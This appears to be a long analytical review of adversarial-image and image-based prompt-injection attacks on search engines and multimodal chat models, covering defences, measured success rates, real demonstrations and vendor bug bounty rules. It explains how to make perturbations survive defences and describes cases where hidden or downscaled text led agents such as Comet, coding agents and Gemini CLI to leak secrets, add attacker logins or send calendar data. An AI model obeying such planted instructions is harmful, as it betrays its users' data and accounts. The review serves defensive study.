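Nearly all photos people upload to a search engine or chat model are ordinary, so a defence that stops attacks but spoils answers about ordinary photos may do more harm than good. To judge a defence, you need to know how often the attack still succeeds, how often the system reads altered images correctly, and how often it reads clean ones correctly. Xu and colleagues report all three for most of the defences they tried against UnivIntruder, but they ran these tests on image classifiers, not on the search engines and chat models.

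### Compression, blurring and resizing

The simplest defence is to change every upload slightly before the model receives it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Blurring replaces each colour value with a weighted average of the values around it. This largely cancels a perturbation that raises one pixel by 16 steps and lowers the next by 16, but it hardly affects the middle of a patch where every pixel is raised by 16. Shrinking a photo usually averages neighbouring pixels too, so it has much the same effect.

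JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, much as pHash does for a whole photo. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step, which is generally larger for fine patterns. For example, a fine pattern with a strength of 20 and a step of 60 rounds to zero and disappears, while a broad pattern with a strength of 43 and a step of 10 only changes to 40.

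These methods mainly remove fine noise, so an attacker needs a perturbation that doesn't depend on it. He can get one by including random changes in the optimisation problem:

minimise the average over random T of ℓ( f(T(x + δ)), t ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here T is a random change to the image, such as UnivIntruder's rotations, M-Attack's crops or IAU-FOA's brightness changes. The blocky targets that Wang and colleagues use in the early rounds of PRAF-Attack may also help, since broad shapes should survive blurring and compression better than fine detail.

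Xu and colleagues tested a detector that compares the CLIP embedding of an image with that of a changed copy. The idea is that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so the embedding should shift more if the image is adversarial. They tried six kinds of change, including JPEG compression at quality 50, blurring, colour changes and rotations of up to 15 degrees. For all six, the scores of clean and adversarial images overlapped too much for the detector to tell them apart. This is only indirect evidence about whether compression or blurring stops the attacks, because they don't report success rates for compressed or blurred images.

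The perturbation seems to survive compression, even under rotations three times as large as those used to compute it. If compression had removed it, the embedding of a monkey disguised as a hen should have moved back towards "monkey", but the detector did not register that shift. This evidence comes from CLIP, though, the model the perturbation was made for. On other models the attack may succeed by a smaller margin, and compression could then be enough to stop it. Commercial services probably resize or recompress many uploads, so the published success rates may already reflect some of this defence.

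### Purification

Purification tries to remove the perturbation by adding much stronger noise and then cleaning the picture. The method DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. It first mixes the altered photo with random noise:

x′ = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the photo remains. If a is 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a budget of 32/255 allows a change of at most 0.25. The noise therefore masks the perturbation at any single pixel. The diffusion model then removes the noise, which should leave a clean version of the photo.

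Random noise hides broad shapes less well than fine detail, because it mostly cancels out across neighbouring pixels. Averaged over 100 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.03. A faint outline of a hen covering hundreds of pixels may therefore survive, and the diffusion model may even restore it along with the rest of the picture.

Xu and colleagues compared DiffPure with two other defences that act when an image arrives. TPAP takes a single gradient step on the image to counteract the adversarial noise. IG-Defense ranks the network's internal units by importance and changes the activity of the critical ones, without altering the image. The table gives each figure before and after the defence.

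| Images | Defence | Clean images read correctly | Attack success | Altered images read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 93.9% → 87.5% | 98.5% → 48.8% | 1.1% → 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | IG-Defense | 93.0% → 85.5% | 97.9% → 23.1% | 1.2% → 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TPAP | 93.0% → 79.5% | 97.9% → 49.0% | 1.2% → 23.2% |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 71.1% → 64.8% | 79.1% → 18.7% | 5.8% → 27.4% |
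| ImageNet | IG-Defense | 76.2% → 52.3% | 83.4% → 11.2% | 5.1% → 31.3% |
| ImageNet | TPAP | 69.8% → 32.4% | 70.6% → 0.6% | 7.5% → 5.2% |

TPAP has the worst result of the six on ImageNet, even though it has the lowest attack success rate. The classifier almost never labels an image "hen" with TPAP, but it labels even fewer altered images correctly than before, and it mislabels two thirds of the clean ones. An attacker who only wants to hide what a photo shows would still succeed about 95% of the time. DiffPure has a similar but smaller problem. After purification, more than half of the altered ImageNet photos get a wrong label other than "hen".

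Whether such a defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of all images is adversarial, the overall accuracy is:

accuracy = (1 − q) · (accuracy on clean images) + q · (accuracy on altered images)

On ImageNet, DiffPure lowers accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 21.6 points on adversarial ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of images are adversarial. The threshold for IG-Defense is about 48%, and TPAP lowers overall accuracy whatever the share of adversarial images. An ordinary service is unlikely to face attacks on that scale. But a company may consider misreading an adversarial image far worse than an ordinary mistake. If it counts one such error as ten ordinary ones, DiffPure breaks even when about 3% of images are adversarial.

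That would still be a lot of attacks, so purifying every upload makes little sense for a general search engine. It makes more sense where attackers have a strong motive and ordinary errors do little harm. A company could also purify a copy of the photo and check whether the answer changes, but the detector's failure suggests that this wouldn't catch UnivIntruder reliably. Purification also changes some answers about clean photos.

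### Adversarial training

A more thorough approach is to train the model on adversarial images. For every training photo, the program looks for the perturbation that misleads the current model most, and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ), where the maximum is over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. Training repeatedly searches for a bad perturbation, so the method requires a lot of compute.

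Xu and colleagues tested 13 such models for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. Some also use specially designed networks, train on unlabelled photos, or combine several models. UnivIntruder succeeded against them 14.7% to 30.4% of the time, compared with an average of 96.5% against ordinary models. The robust models correctly labelled 56% to 64% of the altered images, about the same as IG-Defense's best result.

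The models were trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, whereas UnivIntruder's default laboratory budget was 32/255, so it is encouraging that they resisted the attack at all. They might do better against the 16/255 perturbations used on commercial services, although ordinary CIFAR-10 models are also less vulnerable at that budget, with the attack succeeding 71.1% of the time.

The models that are best on clean images tend to be easier to attack. Between 26% and 30% of attacks succeeded against the three models that classify more than 95% of clean images correctly, compared with 15% to 16% against the three most resistant models, which classify 84% to 90% correctly. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where 37% to 45% of attacks succeeded against three combined models with a clean accuracy above 80%, compared with 18% and 16% against the two models with the lowest clean accuracy (64% and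 66%). Several of the more accurate CIFAR-10 models also needed extra training data, typically millions of images.

Adversarial training looks even better on ImageNet. UnivIntruder made eight robust models label photos "hen" only 6% to 12% of the time. Compared with an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, a robust model of similar design was less accurate on clean photos (76.3% against 81.1%), but the attack succeeded far less often (12.2% against 69.7%). This is a much better trade-off than any of the three test-time defences offers on ImageNet, at least for preventing the attacker's chosen answer. Xu and colleagues don't report how often these models labelled the altered photos correctly. "Hen" was still among the top five labels for 14% to 47% of photos, which matters for a search engine that shows many results.

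For the largest chat models, they consider this kind of training extremely costly and perhaps prohibitive. But the perturbation enters through the image encoder, which is usually much smaller than the language model, so a company might only need to make the encoder robust. An encoder such as CLIP has no fixed labels to learn, but training can keep the embedding of every attacked photo close to the original embedding of the clean one:

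minimise over θ the average of max ‖ f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖², where f₀ is the original encoder

If swapping in a robust encoder works well, the language model receives nearly the same input as before and needs little or no retraining. The encoder will probably lose some fine detail, because learning to ignore faint adversarial patterns may also make it ignore real ones, such as small print or the texture of a fabric. A classifier with 1,000 labels can often work without those details, but people ask chat models about them. We therefore can't tell from the ImageNet results how much worse a chat model would perform with a robust encoder.

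### Hiding the labels

UnivIntruder uses the victim model's list of class labels, so a company might try to keep that list secret or publish a misleading one. Xu and colleagues tried giving the attacker paraphrases of the labels, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane". On ImageNet, this cut the attack's success rate from 77.6% to 74.5% on ResNet models and from 65.8% to 61.0% on VGG models. The drop is presumably small because CLIP places a paraphrase close to the original word.

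Adding 1,000 irrelevant labels to the list had even less effect, and on one group of CIFAR-10 models it raised the attack's success rate from 93.0% to 95.9%. The paper's appendix recommends paraphrased or coarser labels as an easy way to weaken the attack, but its results give little support for paraphrasing, and it doesn't test coarser labels. Hiding labels also does nothing against attacks that don't use them, such as O-Attack.

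### Do stronger models defend themselves?

More reasoning didn't consistently lower the success rate of O-Attack or MPCAttack against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nie and colleagues tested both models at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, because a model that reasons before it answers could in principle detect that something is wrong with a picture. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, and the average similarity rating rose from 0.60 to 0.65. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 interpreted an altered photo as the attacker wanted only when it reasoned.

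One study concludes that reasoning is not a reliable defence and can even make the errors worse. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is doubtful. The test probably used only about 100 photos, so a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. A single example is also weak evidence, since reasoning may have reduced the errors on other photos.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe their results on reasoning models as weaker. The no-query version of VISTA succeeded 81% of the time on OpenAI's o3 and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, compared with 93% on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash in their main tests. These are different models, however, so reasoning may not be the cause. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears both in the main tests and with its "extended thinking" mode:

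| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6, main test | Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 9% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack | 20% | 13% |
| VISTA, no-query | 64% | 60% |

Each test used 100 image pairs, so none of these differences is large enough to show an effect. Both studies therefore fit the proposed explanation for M-Attack's success on reasoning models, that reasoning starts only after the image has been encoded incorrectly.

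Models sometimes detect the manipulation, as GPT-4o did with 24% of UnivIntruder's images. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, the model that best resisted O-Attack, also seems to detect more than most. Nie and colleagues print its answers for six altered photos. Three described the picture as distorted, edited or composite, and a fourth mentioned both the goose from the target image and the fire truck from the original. Seed may resist the attack because it recognises content from both pictures, though six selected examples can't establish that.

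For this reason, Xu and colleagues suggest that chat models could serve as detectors. The difficulty is false alarms, which they don't measure. Suppose 100 of every million uploads are adversarial, and the model detects 24% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary photos. It would then flag 24 adversarial images and about 10,000 ordinary ones. A company couldn't block all of these images, but it could add a mild warning to the answers.

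Comparing the answers of two different models would give limited protection, because the same image can fool both. O-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 with 77.2% of the test images and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 81.6%, so at least 58.8% of the images must have fooled both (77.2 + 81.6 − 100). In the example with the butterfly and the cats, every model shown described the target scene, so a majority vote among them would also have given the wrong answer. Using a more resistant second model, such as Seed, would help more, since between 26% and 49% of the images fooled both Seed and GPT-5.4.

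### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests favour the defender, because the attacker prepared the perturbation for an undefended model. An attacker who knows or guesses the defence d can replace f(x + δ) with f(d(x + δ)) in the optimisation problem and look for a perturbation that survives d. Applying random transformations during the optimisation is a general form of this method, since it prepares the perturbation for many possible changes at once.

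Simple defences are fairly easy for an attacker to account for. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation. If a defence makes random choices, the attacker can average over many of them. A diffusion model is harder to account for because it runs through many steps, each of which needs memory and computing time. This doesn't rule out the attack, since public diffusion models are as easy to download as CLIP.

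An attacker who can query the victim doesn't need to know what the defence is. The answers come from the defence and the model together, so any change to the image that helps the attack works despite the defence. The query-assisted version of VISTA already uses the victim's answers to decide where to put the perturbation, and would do the same with a defended victim. Query limits and monitoring are therefore useful additions to the other defences, although they do nothing against an attack that makes no queries.

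Xu and colleagues use "adaptive defences" to mean defences adapted to UnivIntruder, namely the label changes and the embedding detector. They didn't recompute the perturbation to get past DiffPure, TPAP, IG-Defense or the robust models, though they describe IG-Defense as resilient to adaptive attacks in earlier work. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on models as the companies offer them, without adding defences, so their study doesn't show whether purification or a robust encoder would stop it.

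An adapted attack would probably weaken purification the most, because DiffPure's protection depends on the attacker not designing the perturbation to survive it. Adversarial training has a sounder basis, since the model faces attacks computed against it throughout training. But the 6% to 12% success rate on ImageNet is for one fixed perturbation computed on an ordinary CLIP model. An attacker who also used a public robust model as a surrogate might do considerably better.

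## What has been shown outside the laboratory?

Evidence that these attacks matter in practice comes in four steps, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. The attack fools a commercial model through its API, the interface that lets other companies' programs use the model.
2. The attack works in the public product, such as a search page or a chat website.
3. Someone demonstrates a harmful consequence, such as stolen data.
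4. A real attacker uses the method against a real victim.

Adversarial images have reached the second step, and one experiment with reverse image search came close to the third. Simpler attacks, which put readable instructions into a picture, have clearly reached it.

### Success through an API

The evidence is strongest that attacks can make commercial chat models misread images. O-Attack, a no-query method by Nie and colleagues, succeeded in 77% to 82% of attempts on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one example, a single image led six commercial models to answer as if it showed a market, whether the prompt asked for a description or asked a question about the image.

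These results matter most to businesses that build products on another company's API. For example, an online shop whose software sends customers' photos to GPT-5.4 uses the model under conditions close to those in the tests. A chat website may process uploads differently, so it needs a separate test.

Some research presented as a threat to businesses has not reached even the first step. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, a news release from Florida International University, warns of what an altered panda photo could do to "your business's AI agent". But the tests it describes used BLIP-2, an open model. They also tried to make the model break its safety rules, and attacks with that goal transferred very badly between models in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues. The study should concern businesses that run small open models themselves,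 but it isn't evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Success in the public product

Several of the search engine studies count as evidence from outside the laboratory because the researchers used the live services. Xu and colleagues, for example, submitted their photos by hand to Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD.

For current chat models, the best evidence is a browser test by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. They uploaded 100 adversarial images, made with the no-query version of VISTA, to the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attack succeeded 92% of the time overall, even though they didn't know how these websites process uploads. In their examples, all three models described a perturbed panda as a dog and a perturbed pizza as elephants, and Claude listed leatherworking tools when shown a perturbed photo of a dog.

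The 92% is suspiciously high, because the same method averaged 79.3% on these three models in the main test and there is no obvious reason why a website would make it work better. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy write that they "select" the 100 images but don't explain how. They may have chosen images that had already worked. If so, the 92% is the share of those images that also work on the websites, and the success rate for a random image would be closer to 0.793 × 0.92, or 73%.

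The paper also doesn't give a rate for each product. If all three received the same number of uploads, Claude's rate must have been at least 76%, because the other two can't have exceeded 100%. Claude's rate in the main test was only 64%, which again suggests that the images weren't a random sample. It also isn't certain which GPT model answered, since the caption of one example names GPT-5.5. The test shows that many of these images work on the public websites, but it doesn't give a reliable success rate.

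A separate test suggests why the images survive. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy processed 50 adversarial images in eight ways before giving them to GPT-4o and GPT-5:

| Processing | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 94% | 90% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 92% | 92% |
| Resizing to 512 × 512 pixels | 92% | 96% |
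| Resizing to 768 × 768 pixels | 90% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, made almost no difference. Averaging neighbouring pixels blocked the most attacks, but more than half still worked. The study tested only 50 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The resizing results are also less informative than they look, because both tests enlarged the study's 224-pixel-wide images, while a website is more likely to shrink a large photo.

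People using a chat website also phrase their requests in different ways. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four ways of asking what the picture shows, and the attack's success rate on each model varied by at most 3 percentage points. The result might differ for other questions, such as whether a mushroom is edible or what a chair costs.

### From a wrong answer to harm

Wrong search results do harm only if someone relies on them. In the tests on Taobao and JD, the researchers altered the search photo, and a shopper who uploads a picture of safety netting and gets chickens will notice the error. A dishonest seller would gain more by planting an altered product photo in the shop's index, as Xiao and Wang suggested. But they tested this only on networks they had trained themselves, and the closest Zhang and colleagues came to a real shopping site was a small demonstration application. Neither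 study shows that a seller could divert customers on a large shopping site.

Fact-checking provides a better example, since many people check a suspicious picture by searching for other copies of it. Hao and colleagues' stronger alteration of the Pennsylvania ballot picture stopped Google and TinEye from finding the newspaper report that explained the scene and corrected a false claim people had actually made. This falls just short of the third step because nobody measured whether the report's absence would have misled anyone. A careful reader could still have found the report by searching for a few words about the scene.

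In a benchmark, altered images have reduced commercial chat models' detection of unsafe content, according to Nie and colleagues.

The harm may also come long after the user uploads the picture. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* describes an attacker who posts an altered image online and waits for someone to download it and show it to a chat model. The model answers normally until the user asks about a certain subject, then responds with a message the attacker chose. The user would have little reason to suspect a picture from much earlier in the conversation.

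Adversarial images can do more harm when they target agents, because agents act on the images they process. An agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks, such as clicking on web pages, sending emails or editing files. Many agents work from screenshots, which contain whatever images a website displays. If an agent is shopping for its user, a wrong description of one product photo might be enough to make it buy the wrong thing.

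Stealing data is harder because the agent has to take specific actions, such as opening a particular file and sending it to a particular address. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) argue that reported success rates of 60% to 80% for universal perturbations mix up cases where the perturbation merely changes the model's output with cases where the attacker's chosen content appears in it. If an altered image changed an agent's behaviour in 70 of 100 trials but produced the attacker's chosen action in only 5, it would be much more useful for disrupting the agent than for controlling it.

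### Text that people overlook

Most attacks that have been shown to control agents use words. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model will read while working for someone else. If the instructions are in a picture, the user may never notice them. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model or a gradient, because multimodal models can read text in images.

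Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, tested a hidden-text attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Users can screenshot a web page and ask Comet's assistant about it. The test page contained instructions in a colour so close to the background that people could hardly see them. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the language model with the user's question, without distinguishing the two. The model treated the hidden text as commands, which could direct it to misuse the browser's tools.

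This attack clearly worked on a public product. The possible consequences are serious, because such a browser can act in any account the user has signed in to, including email and banking. But Chaikin and Sahib describe those consequences as a risk and don't report any stolen money or data. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, so they have some interest in a rival's flaws. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, without mentioning a fix.

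Chaikin and Sahib found that even visible text on a page could override the user's request in Fellou, another AI browser. The user only had to ask the assistant to go to the page. Both browsers are vulnerable because they don't separate the user's requests from the content of websites. Faint text makes the attack harder to notice. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that companies keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, and that the assistant open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks it to.

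Hidden text has also worked on agents that write software. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* identifies the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City, who disclosed the method on 11 July 2026.

Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a pull request, in which a programmer proposes changes to a shared software project. It includes a harmless-looking image that contains instructions, and a settings file that directs coding agents to follow them. A human reviewer is likely to read the code and skip the image. Nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for something unrelated. The agent then reads the image, copies the contents of a file where developers keep passwords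 and access keys, and writes them into the new code as a list of numbers. If the project is public, the attacker can presumably copy the numbers and decode them.

The result depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same instructions and refused to follow them. Every other model the researchers tried in Claude Code also refused. Malwarebytes advises companies to limit which secrets an agent can reach, inspect images and other attachments, and watch for agents that try to read passwords without good reason.

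A better coding tool would help less against an adversarial image than against malicious instructions in a file. The tool can be built to treat instructions from a file as untrusted, because they are still recognisable as instructions. An image that makes the model misidentify a monkey as a hen contains no suspicious command for the tool to refuse.

The evidence for a third demonstration is weaker. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports claims by the company DeepKeep about a similar attack, which it calls InkJect. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. Because of instructions in an image, the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use. DeepKeep says GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are vulnerable.

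Davison writes that success rates varied between models but doesn't give them. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest, since its chief technology officer uses the finding to argue that businesses need "purpose-built security". The company disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Davison doesn't mention a fix. Still, the claim is plausible, because the ASSET researchers achieved something similar with different tools.

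### Images that change when they shrink

An attacker can also hide text that is invisible in the full-size picture but appears when the picture is shrunk. Many products shrink large images before passing them to a model. The simplest way to shrink an image from 1,000 pixels wide to 250 is to keep every fourth pixel in each direction, which leaves one pixel in 16. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. The attacker makes the words appear by changing the pixels that are kept or given the most weight.

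The security company Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), used this method to steal data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that lets it operate other applications. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture whose shrunken version contained instructions, Gemini sent information from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking for confirmation.

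This demonstrates the whole third step, from the upload to the theft, but it depended on a setting that automatically approves all of the assistant's actions. The researchers describe this setting as Zapier's default, so a user could have it on without choosing it.

They also report that the image-scaling attack worked on Gemini's website and API, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another AI assistant. They don't give success rates or describe any theft through these products, so those results belong on the first and second steps. Vertex AI Studio is particularly misleading because it displays the full-size image instead of the one the model receives.

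Image-scaling attacks usually require some queries to the target. Products shrink images in different ways, and the researchers had to upload test patterns to work out each product's method. An attacker would need to do the same, but only once per product, and could then use the result for any number of images.

Trail of Bits recommends that companies stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If a product has to shrink them, it should show users the version the model will receive. The researchers consider it more important to ensure that text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. That rule would also help against hidden text in screenshots and code projects. Trail of Bits doesn't report a fix by Google or Genspark.

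### Which route would an attacker choose?

Each of the three methods suits a different purpose:

| | Adversarial image | Hidden text | Image scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Public models and a few minutes of computing per image | An image editor | Knowledge of how the product shrinks images |
| What the attacker controls | What the picture seems to show | Instructions to the model | Instructions to the model |
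| What can go wrong | The perturbation may not transfer | The model may refuse, or someone may notice the text | The model may refuse, or the product may not shrink the image |
| Highest step reached | Public product | Harmful consequence | Harmful consequence |

An adversarial image takes little computing time to make. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, M-Attack took about one minute per image and the no-query version of VISTA about six, or three if it stopped early. A more important difference between text and images is that text gives an attacker more precise control. An attacker can use a sentence to specify which file to read and where to send it, while a perturbation mostly changes what the model recognizes in the image. Someone who wants to steal data from an agent would therefore probably choose text.

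Text hidden in an image is much less useful against an image search engine. A faint sentence in a photo of a monkey won't make Google return hens or stop TinEye from finding copies of the photo. Adversarial images contain no instructions, so they also have an advantage against products that refuse to follow instructions in files. They are most likely to appeal to people who want a machine to misidentify a picture, such as sellers trying to distort search results or people spreading misleading photos.

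Even then, a simpler edit may be enough. The Pennsylvania picture needed only a crop and a false claim to mislead people.

### Use by real attackers

Researchers and security companies carried out all the demonstrations above, so none reaches the fourth step. Report titles can be misleading. For example, NSFOCUS presents Ghostcommit as an "incident case", but Malwarebytes describes it as a proof of concept. Counting such reports as attacks would overestimate how often criminals use these methods.

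A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that criminals don't use adversarial images, because a successful attack looks like one of the many ordinary mistakes chat models make. If a service received a million photos a day and misread 5% of them, a hundred successful attacks would raise the number of errors from 50,000 to 50,100. Nobody is likely to examine those hundred photos for perturbations.

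The chance of hearing about an attack depends on how many attacks there are and how often someone detects and reports one. If each attack has a 1% chance of leading to a report, 50 independent attacks would produce no reports about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). With 300 attacks, that would fall to about 5%. The real chance of a report could be much lower than 1%, since a no-query attack leaves no trail of failed attempts.

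Hidden text should be easier to trace than perturbations. An investigator who finds a strange login system in a website's code, or an email that the user never meant to send, can look at what the agent read beforehand. The instructions will still be in the image, and increasing the contrast or shrinking the picture in the right way will reveal them. A lack of reported hidden-text attacks would therefore be somewhat more reassuring than a lack of reported perturbation attacks.

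A search company could look for adversarial images in its own records. Many uploads are copies of pictures already in the index, so the company could compare the two versions pixel by pixel. A small difference wouldn't prove an attack, because compression also changes pixels slightly. But compression would be an unlikely explanation if the difference contained the outline of an object that isn't in the original, such as a hen.

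## How do companies and public bodies treat these findings?

A company that hears about an adversarial image has to decide whether it reveals a security flaw or an ordinary mistake. The decision affects which team handles the report, how urgently it acts, and whether the researcher gets a reward. Conventional software flaws are easier to classify. If a website shows one customer's orders to another, programmers can usually reproduce the fault and correct the code. Chat models misread some photos even when no one is attacking them, and there is no single line of code to correct. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists adversarial examples among the new attacks on AI products and notes that AI flaws are harder to classify, report and repair because the attacks often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models.

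### When is a misread image a security flaw?

Many companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google (2023) published criteria that covered adversarial images under "adversarial perturbation", which it defined as an input that produces a deterministic but highly unexpected output. A report qualified if an attacker could reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and gain from it, but not if the wrong output offered no feasible way to harm Google or its users. A content filter is a security control, so an image that evades moderation would fit these criteria much better than one that makes image search mistake a monkey for a hen.

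The 2023 wording may no longer apply. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contained the same criteria, but in October 2025 the company moved AI issues from that programme to a new one. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report content-based safety concerns through each product's feedback function instead, because it records details such as the model version.

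Rewards in Google's new programme depend on what the attack does to the victim. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product. These products include the AI features of Google Search and the Gemini apps. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that an issue counts as AI-related only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it. An attack on an image search engine that only compares embeddings might therefore not qualify.

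SecurityWeek also reports that Google excludes prompt injections. The exclusion probably covers only prompts that people enter in their own sessions, since hidden instructions from a third party are an obvious way to cause the account changes that Google pays people to report.

Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws includes "input perturbation", such as altering an image to fool a classifier. The flaw is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user must first do something, such as click a link. If the attacker can only influence the output, the flaw is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its principles for responsible AI. The same three levels apply to prompt injection, so an altered image and a hidden instruction that cause the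 same theft get the same rating, unless one is easier to carry out.

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft expects its own designers to consider even inputs that only reduce a model's confidence in the correct answer, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bug bounty in March for harmful problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take another harmful action. The announcement doesn't mention images. Instructions hidden in a picture would presumably count because they are text. A perturbation contains no text, but it might qualify under a broader category for harmful actions by agents, which requires plausible and material harm. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward if they create a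 direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy. Perturbation attacks would have difficulty meeting the remedy requirement, because making an image encoder robust is a major project.

For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires that the behaviour be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the success rates in research papers, because it measures how often one demonstration works when repeated, while those rates measure the share of different images that worked. An attack that fails on most images could still meet the requirement if the researcher finds one image that works reliably.

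Neither of Anthropic's bug bounty programmes covers a picture that makes Claude describe a panda as a dog. The public programme is limited to infrastructure and code. Its 7 May 2026 version excludes problems with a model's answers, including hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for safety issues. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques that make a model break its rules whatever the prompt.

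### A wrong product and a wrong payment

The table shows how the four companies' rules would probably apply to two hypothetical attacks if the targeted product were theirs. In the first, a seller plants an altered photo in a shop's search index so that searches for a competitor's shoes return his own. In the second, a fraudster sends an altered document to a company whose AI agent handles payments, and the agent approves a payment it should have refused.

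| Company | Search returns the wrong product | Agent approves the wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Excluded, since no account or data changes | Covered, if the payment counts as a change to the victim's account |
| Microsoft | Content-related issue | Critical, or Important if the user has to take part |
| OpenAI | Excluded without a direct path to user harm | Covered as a harmful action by an agent |
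| Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded if the only fault is the model's answer |

The seller's trick could cost the competitor a lot of money, but it earns no reward under any of these rules because the buyer sees an ordinary pair of shoes and nobody has broken into an account.

In the payment case, Microsoft's highest rating would apply if the company's agent processes incoming mail automatically, and the lower one probably would if an employee has to upload the document. Anthropic also puts some of the responsibility on users. Its coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode that accepts all edits automatically. If an edited file then causes other software to run something harmful, Anthropic doesn't treat this as a vulnerability in Claude Code.

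The payment case has some experimental support. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes altered images that make shopping agents ignore price limits. The attack succeeded on GPT-4o 13% of the time with one open chat model as the surrogate and 16% with another. Combining the two raised this to 41%, and adding two more models raised it only to 45%. The reported figures are rounded, so small differences between them mean little. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a purchase above a price limit does less damage than a large transfer to a fraudster.

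### Did the researchers tell the companies?

Nie and colleagues' ethics statement for O-Attack doesn't mention notifying anyone. It says the method is for authorised testing of systems, and warns that the success rates don't show that every model or application is equally vulnerable. Their code is public.

Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic asks people to wait for written confirmation before disclosing a vulnerability, and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Waiting works well for flaws that can be fixed quickly. An attack computed on public CLIP models may keep working until companies replace or retrain their encoders, so a delay of a few months might not protect users much. Telling the companies would still be useful, because they could test their products and warn customers who rely on them for sensitive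 decisions.

Companies can also fail to disclose flaws that researchers report to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies rewarded researchers for finding prompt injections in agents and then kept quiet about the flaws. Businesses that use these agents need to know about the flaws to decide what access to give the agents.

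### Public standards and the EU AI Act

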